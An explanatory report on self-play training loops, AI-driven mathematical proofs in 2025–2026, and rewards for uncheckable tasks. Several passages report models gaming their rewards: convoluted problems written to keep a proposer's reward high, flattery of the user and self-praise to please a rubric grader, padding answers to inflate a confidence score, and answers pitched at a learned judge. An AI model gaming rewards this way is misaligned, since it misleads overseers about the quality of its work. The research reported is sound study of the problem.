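If the solver attempts each puzzle eight times, a puzzle it solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it solves seven times gets 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

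The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop trained it only on coding tasks.

Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero beat the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems by 1.8 points, but the comparison depends on the starting model. Among models built from the coding version of Qwen, the best one trained on curated problems scored 44.3, well below Absolute Zero. Among those built from the general version, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, and a model trained on 57,000 curated problems scored 48.6. So the self-written puzzles were competitive with human-curated problems, but not clearly better.

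Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. Training the proposer helped only slightly. The general 7-billion-parameter model scored just 1.4 points lower when the researchers trained it only as a solver.

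### R-Zero and the majority vote

A Python interpreter can run a program, but it can't tell whether the answer to a word problem is right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger earns

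*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers match, 0.4 when eight out of ten do, and 0 when they all do. In each round the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers matched.

The weakness is that a solver can agree with itself and be wrong, and training on a wrong label then strengthens the error. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers and, in a separate analysis, Gemini's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

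| Round | Average mathematics score | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not measured | 42% |

Most of the 6.5-point gain came in the first round, and the score fell in the fourth. The peak was close to the 49.0 the same model reached when trained on human-labelled problems. Training on those problems after two rounds of R-Zero gave 51.3, higher than either method alone.

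The labels got worse as the questions got harder, which Huang told the technology news site VentureBeat was a fundamental problem for the approach. But bad labels can't fully explain why the models' scores eventually fell. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse also plays a part. The smallest model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Much larger models may therefore keep improving for longer, but a handful of small models is a weak basis for predicting how much longer.

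### Instructions and software bugs

Many requests don't have a single correct answer to vote on. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, instead used a reward model, a separate network that scores how good an answer seems. One language model both writes the instructions and answers them. It is trained to write instructions that lead to low-scoring answers, and to answer them with high scores.

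The researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model that could already follow instructions. After self-play training, the model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. An unimproved model would have won about 33%, because the original wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions gave 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%.

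Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, and these answers earned high scores but weren't useful. The researchers added a second score for quality, from a frozen copy of the original model, and found that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely". But they don't report scores for each round, so it is unclear whether the model would also keep improving. The method is "data-free" only in a narrow sense, since the reward model was trained on a large collection of human and AI preferences.

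Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, gave their model real software repositories, which are much richer material. In one role, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, plants a bug, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. Automatic checks confirm that the bug breaks tests that used to pass and that every changed file contributes to it. In the other role, the model sees what it removed from the tests and has to repair the code. A failed repair can be reused as a new, more complex bug.

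The starting model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the model had not practised on such descriptions. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a baseline, which was the same starting model trained in the same repositories with human-written or human-curated issues and tests.

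| System | Starting model | Gain | Same starting model with existing tasks | Where the gain levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 to 50.4 | 44.3 at best | Still rising after 200 steps; the 3B model levelled off around then |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 to 49.1 | 49.0 | Round 3, then a fall |
| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wins 40.6%, compared with 33% for no change | Wins 40.9% | Not reported |
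| Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model, 32B | 10.4 and 7.8 points | Lower throughout | Steady improvement during the run |

### Why the loops stall

In 2026 researchers began to run these loops for longer and study why they stop working. In the most detailed account, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean and had a proposer write easier, related problems as stepping stones. Lean checked every proof, so wrong labels could not disrupt training.

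The proposer still gamed its reward when that reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. It increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements that joined many claims with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The solver could prove enough of these problems to keep the proposer's reward high, but practising on them did little to help it prove the target theorems. A version that never saw the targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

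Freezing the proposer prevents this drift, but the solver soon masters everything that a fixed proposer tends to write. Training can also stall because of the solver. With one common training method, the solver's answers became nearly identical across attempts, so it either always solved a problem or never did. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from.

Filtering generated tasks seems to matter more than using the reward to fine-tune their difficulty. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of rewards and filters on two kinds of programming task, and found that removing the filter caused irreversible collapse whatever the reward. Similarly, Wei and colleagues replaced their bug-writing reward with a simple pass or fail on the automatic checks, with almost no loss in performance.

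Progress is also limited when the verifier stays the same while the solver improves. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that current loops rely on checking being easier than solving, so they mainly improve skills that are easy to check. A fixed verifier is enough if it is always right, as a Python interpreter is about what a program does. But a learned judge has to improve with the solver, because once the solver surpasses it, further training can only teach the solver to produce answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

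Liu and colleagues also explain stalling in terms of *learnable information*, the structure in a set of tasks that a particular model can pick up. A task that is too easy contains nothing new for the model, and one that is too hard is noise to it. Liu and colleagues think a model of fixed size and computing power will eventually run out of learnable information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that further training after that point resembles a model imitating its own answers.

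A model training in a closed loop could still improve a great deal at mathematics and code, but it won't learn anything that their rules don't imply. Wei and colleagues point out that someone who could only interact with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python without learning what real codebases contain. Their system gets that knowledge from repositories that people wrote.

### Remedies

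Bailey and colleagues tied each new problem to a theorem the solver had not yet proved. They also added a guide, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the starting model that scores problems for relevance and clarity. The loop then ran for 200 rounds. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each theorem. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

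This is the best evidence that a stalled loop can be restarted, but the improvement has a limit. The curve the researchers fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. That gap is only 1.6 points, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the guide's contribution is modest. They also expect a frozen guide to be too weak for the hardest problems. The targets came from an existing collection of mathematics problems, so people still decided what the model worked towards.

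Other remedies add a little human data or retrain the judge. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the challenger and give the solver practice. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the challenger and solver. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that OCNR and R-Diverse, two methods designed to stabilise R-Zero, helped only slightly. R-Zero averaged 49.1 on seven mathematics tests, while OCNR and R-Diverse averaged 49.6 and 49.8.

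Some loops have not stalled yet. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, accuracy was still rising after five rounds, two more than planned. That is longer than R-Zero lasted, but still a short run.

### Small experiments and frontier models

The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. The leading companies have far more computing power and might get much further, but much less is known about their methods than about those in the academic papers, and the few available facts don't settle the question. According to Bailey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems, which is the frozen design they found inferior. We can't tell from the number of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments how many of them a model wrote, or whether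 the tasks get harder as the model improves.

So far, none of these experiments has shown open-ended improvement. Models can write problems that are about as useful as human ones, which supports step 1 because the supply of problems need not run out when people stop writing them. Step 2 holds for a while, and for longer when something outside the model checks the answers and filters the tasks. The evidence for step 3 is weaker. The small prover solved theorems that ordinary training could not reach, but they were school and undergraduate problems. All the systems took tests made of problems that people already knew how to solve, so a model could get a perfect score without discovering anything new.

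## AI mathematics from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

The small prover in the last section practised on problems that people had already solved. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous unsolved problems, ending in November with the Riemann hypothesis. Apart from games, self-training with a verifier has gone furthest in mathematics, so mathematics is the best place to test step 3. The test is difficult because developers have published a lot about what their systems proved but very little about how they trained them.

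### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described its method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

The system treats a proof in Lean as a game like those AlphaZero played. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the program wins when nothing remains. Suppose it has to show that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. One legal move splits this into two goals, divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3, and the program then has to prove both. It learns like this:

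1. A Gemini language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of each statement, using a neural network to suggest promising steps.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training on the successful proofs makes similar steps more likely, so the next searches can reach harder statements.
5. For a very hard problem, the system generates many variants, trains on the ones it manages to prove, and returns to the original. In the example, it might first try only even values of *n*, or ask whether *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30.

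With 80 statements for each original problem, some translations are bound to be wrong. This does little harm, because Lean checks each proof against the statement as translated, and AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem. R-Zero's majority vote had no such protection. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof relied on human work. People wrote the million problems, and Gemini learned from human text how to translate them.

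At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, which brought their combined score to silver-medal level. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

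### From olympiad gold to open problems

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The general-purpose reasoning model wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean, and three former olympiad medallists graded them, according to The Decoder. Members of the team told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and had let the model think for hours on the kind of problem that used to get a few minutes. The extra time brought surprisingly large gains.

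In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The same month, Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude was turning a known argument into one that a computer could check.

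### Navier–Stokes: which statement OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the fluid's acceleration. The condition on the right means the fluid doesn't compress.

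The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a fluid that starts out smoothly, with no outside force acting on it, will move smoothly forever. C and D say that the motion can break down under a smooth outside force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, reports a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the speed of a shrinking vortex grows without bound in a finite time, although the fluid's total energy stays finite.

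One can choose almost any motion for the fluid and use the equation to calculate the force *f* that would produce it. But if the speed goes to infinity, the calculated force usually does too. The proof needed a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that *f* remains smooth. The proof does not show whether a fluid with no outside force can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

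OpenAI's staff steered the effort a good deal. They chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved it, and had some groups of AI agents try to prove smoothness and others try to disprove it. They also set easier problems, including the case of a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. After nearly 100 agents solved that case in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them the solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

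Human mathematicians had also developed the underlying method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building solutions out of infinitely many layers, which together produce a breakdown. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes both OpenAI's work and the closely related results of Alpöge and Buckmaster as relying heavily on this method. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in their research. OpenAI states that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

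### The 722 manuscripts

The results of 6 October involved much less steering. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average computation was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

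*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of everything the model tried. By the time of the review, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. The low success rate matters little where Lean can identify the valid proofs.

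People still chose the 4,000 questions, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. The most important result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was produced outside the usual procedure and presumably took far more than three hours. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have since worked through the proof themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

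### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The October proof showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

The difference matters for counting primes. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below *x*. The October result limits its error to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. If we ignore smaller factors, the error in estimating that number could be as large as 100 trillion under the October result, but only 100 million under the full hypothesis.

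Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted every step.

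The first and third checks matter because Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one.

The contributions of Alpöge and Claude are hard to separate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI published an argument that became its starting point, to 16 November. In the account it quotes from Alpöge, he had noticed how two ideas fitted together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

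Mathematicians had long been able to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain functions, using the fact that a function can have the same zero several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates repeated zeros with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. In one of its steps, Claude proposed making the chain about √*X* links long for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

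Claude had tried the problem before with less help. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, had failed to prove it but raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The different result in November may be due to Alpöge's guidance, to OpenAI's argument, which did not exist in August, or to both.

People are still working to understand the result. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the computer checks and also confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, drafted with three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

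A sceptic could discount the earlier results because, with 4,000 attempts, the famous problems AI solved were bound to be partly those that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because for decades people had named it in advance as the test.

### Where the ability came from

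These systems' skill might come from proofs they generated in training, from pretraining on human mathematics, or from the computation they used on each problem. AlphaProof is the only one for which outsiders can see how self-generated proofs contributed.

| Result | What the developer has disclosed about training | Computation spent on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | The method, including training on its own Lean proofs | Up to three days |
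| OpenAI's olympiad gold, 2025 | General-purpose reinforcement learning, without details of the data | Hours |
| Navier–Stokes | No method, only that training began on 28 August and was continuing | 130 billion tokens |
| The October results | No method | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
| The Riemann hypothesis | No method | Not published |

Pretraining clearly helped. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono doubts that he could ask a question that AI can't connect to a particular area of mathematics. A model gets such broad knowledge from pretraining. Pachocki's loss figures fit this too, since the OpenAI model that began producing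 major mathematical results predicted text much better than GPT-4.

Computation mattered as well, especially for Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens, which would mean the Navier–Stokes proof took 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result. Quanta reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the proof's cost at several million dollars, while Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts it at $15 million or more. The agents generated an enormous amount of material in those 88 hours and built on one another's partial results, but this was a search, and nobody has said that any model trained on the material.

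Reinforcement learning with a verifier very probably contributed too, since it improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o3, but how much it contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require giving the same open problems and the same computing budget to versions of one model with and without that training, and no company has published such a test.

The overall argument does not depend heavily on the exact shares. AlphaProof trained on its own proofs and got better, which is what step 2 requires. The proofs of 2026 were in no human text, and experts had failed to find them for decades, so step 3 holds in a major intellectual field. AI got there with the help of human text, human guidance and a great deal of searching, not through self-training alone.

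### Proving theorems and asking questions

Two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that it was too early for mathematicians to conclude they would soon be obsolete. Machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and much algebraic manipulation after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects the same to happen with proof. He ranks asking the right questions and founding new fields above proof.

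The argument that questions matter rests on how many are possible. A line of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols has about 10¹³⁶ possible forms, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that settled each statement in a microsecond would almost never find one worth settling, yet mathematicians somehow go straight to the good ones. Ord also makes the argument in terms of information. If writing down a theorem takes 200 bits, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the proof supplies the last.

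Ord thinks new fields matter even more. Nobody could ask about the variance of a distribution before probability theory existed. The basic ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord finds little evidence either way on whether AI will ever create new fields, and notes that developers have neither good training data nor a checkable reward for finding good questions.

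In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the ability to solve well-defined problems must be worth a great deal by itself, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. He accepts that founding topology matters more to mathematics than settling any one conjecture, but thinks that in AI research, solving well-defined problems matters more than founding new fields.

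The two positions are compatible, and anyone who claims that AI will become superhuman at everything needs to answer both. Patel is right that a system can go beyond human knowledge by answering questions people have posed. But a system that could do only that would fall short of the best mathematicians in an important part of their work.

The proofs make Ord's line a little less sharp. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and smaller results). Some came from Mathlib, but someone or something had to decide that the rest were worth stating. Choosing a useful lemma is a modest form of asking a good question. Training can reward this form because a lemma is useful if it helps to prove the target, whereas the value of a new field may take a century to become clear.

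Terence Tao told Patel in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the proof turns out to contain a new type of mathematics, Ord's case will look weaker, but nobody yet understands the proof well enough to tell.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people have a different role: mathematicians decide which theorems matter to them. According to Braverman, no machine can take over that decision, however good its suggestions, because human interests are the standard. This may well be true, but it concerns who has the authority to decide and doesn't settle whether AI will surpass people at mathematical work.

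### Carry-over from mathematics

Step 4 concerns fields without a checker, so success in mathematics can't settle it. Even Yudkowsky, who considers the Riemann proof a grave warning, expects its methods to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams describes a possible world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* gives the example of the Prussian legal code of 1794, an attempt to settle every possible case by logic in more than 17,000 articles. The code left technical terms undefined, so readers had to consult Roman law, and many situations still had no answer. Judges could not consult precedent and relied on their own interpretation. A perfect theorem prover would not have helped them much, because the difficulty was deciding what the words meant and what the law ought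 to do.

The 2025 olympiad gold medal is some evidence in the other direction. The model that won it had general-purpose training and wrote in prose, so strong mathematical reasoning does not depend on working inside Lean. But an olympiad proof is either right or wrong, and the markers could agree on which it was. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for AGI will be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

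## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. No program can check whether a company hired the right manager, whether a film is well edited, or whether a research idea is worth two years of someone's time. Step 4 of the argument requires that skill at checkable tasks carry over to such work. If it doesn't, developers need some other way to score the work.

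### Why these tasks are harder to train on

Reinforcement learning needs many scores, and for these tasks the scores are slow to obtain, expensive or open to dispute. An employer may need a year to find out how good a new manager is, and even then the results may be due to luck. Experts can judge some work sooner, but not millions of times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, one expert working full time would need about 220 years to score them all. Experts may well disagree, too, for example when they rank the same eulogies.

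Developers therefore often train one model to imitate the experts' judgement and use it to train another. The judge model is fast and cheap, but it responds to features that usually accompany good work, and the model being trained can learn to produce those features without doing good work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

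Even programming has this problem, because a bug fix can work and still leave the code harder to maintain. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

### Scoring guides, confidence and preference models

One substitute for a verifier is a rubric, a written scoring guide that a grading model applies. A rubric for a medical question might give points for naming the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor, and deduct points for a wrong dose. The grading model then answers several narrow questions instead of deciding whether the whole answer is good.

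Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. Its scores on open-ended tests rose by 5.2%, with the clearest gains in the humanities, and it outscored the much larger DeepSeek-V3. But the model also learned to get higher scores by complimenting the user's question at the start and praising its own answer at the end, so the researchers had to add a rubric that penalised this. They also found that when they trained the model on creative writing and strict instruction-following at the same time, progress on one held back the other.

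Another method rewards the model for being confident, because models tend to be more certain when they are right. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with its own certainty as the only reward. It did about as well at mathematics as a copy trained with the correct answers. Its score on a coding test rose by 65% from a low starting point, while the score of the copy trained with the correct answers did not improve.

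Models can game this reward too. When the researchers measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned within about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy extra problem raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model prevented this.

Liu and colleagues describe three related methods, VeriFree, NOVER and RLPR, that give a higher reward to reasoning that makes the model assign more probability to a known reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to a question about why a bridge collapsed is "metal fatigue". Reasoning that raises the probability of those words from 10% to 60% gets a higher reward than reasoning that leaves it at 10%. These methods can handle answers that are too varied for a fixed rule to match, but somebody has to supply the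 reference answer.

The most established substitute for an automatic check is a preference model, which learns from comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how long such a model stays useful as answers are optimized for its score. Human scoring would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large preference model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then used the smaller models' scores to select answers and to train a language model to produce higher-scoring ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

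In one version, the system wrote *n* answers and kept the one that the small judge liked best. The gain in the large model's score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* describes how helpful the small judge is at first and *β* how quickly it becomes misleading. The distance *d* measures how far the selected answers are from the model's ordinary output. For a choice among *n* answers, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the system picks the answer the small judge scores highest out of about 147. Picking from 10,000 answers gives a gain of only 0.81, although the small judge gives the chosen answer a higher score. With a larger judge, the system can choose among more answers before the gain starts to fall.

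Developers can still use a judge like this if they stop training against it early enough. DeepSeek, for example, used preference models for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1.

The problem may still affect leading models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what its user wanted. Too much training against a learned judge could cause this, but it isn't clear from outside OpenAI whether it did.

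### Controlled experiments on carry-over

Developers would not need a good score for every kind of work if skills carried over well enough from one kind to another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly elsewhere.

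These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of a single 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate written solutions, and others were trained by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by imitation often got worse at other tasks, while the gains from reinforcement learning transferred well to areas such as science questions, planning and coding.

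This is good evidence that the training method matters, and it favours the method the leading companies now rely on. But most of the other tests also had answers that a program could check, and transferring skill from algebra to multiple-choice physics is a much smaller step than transferring it to running a company.

The choice of model can also distort results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the model had already learned. Other model families often gained nothing from random rewards. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues also used a Qwen model, so some of its improvement may have little to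 do with the confidence reward.

### Unfamiliar games and world events

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1%.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. His separate post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79%. Astra reached 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that Astra needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

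The games were designed to be unfamiliar, so this rapid progress is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have practised. However, developers could have trained their models on similar games after the release, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they did. The games also show only that a model can handle new tasks with clear, checkable outcomes, which is just part of what step 4 requires.

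Astra illustrates the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional work that matches industry standards, but 凤凰网 reports that early tester Theo Browne called Astra OpenAI's worst model launch ever. He did praise its code reviews and some of its original solutions. A model that can work out a game's unstated goal may still misread what a user wants but has not said, perhaps because a game gives much clearer feedback.

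Forecasting is closer to ordinary judgement. Whether a government will fall by June depends on politics and personalities, and no program can check a forecast when it is made, though events eventually settle it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

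| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before.

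Robert de Neufville, who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he cites a second benchmark, ForecastBench, on which AI agents are statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the result, but the Metaculus scores also support his view.

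These bots are evidence of carry-over if their skill comes from general training, and much of it seems to. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. But forecasting suits AI unusually well for a task that depends on judgement, because the news supplies a huge number of past questions with known answers, which developers can use to improve the models or the programs around them.

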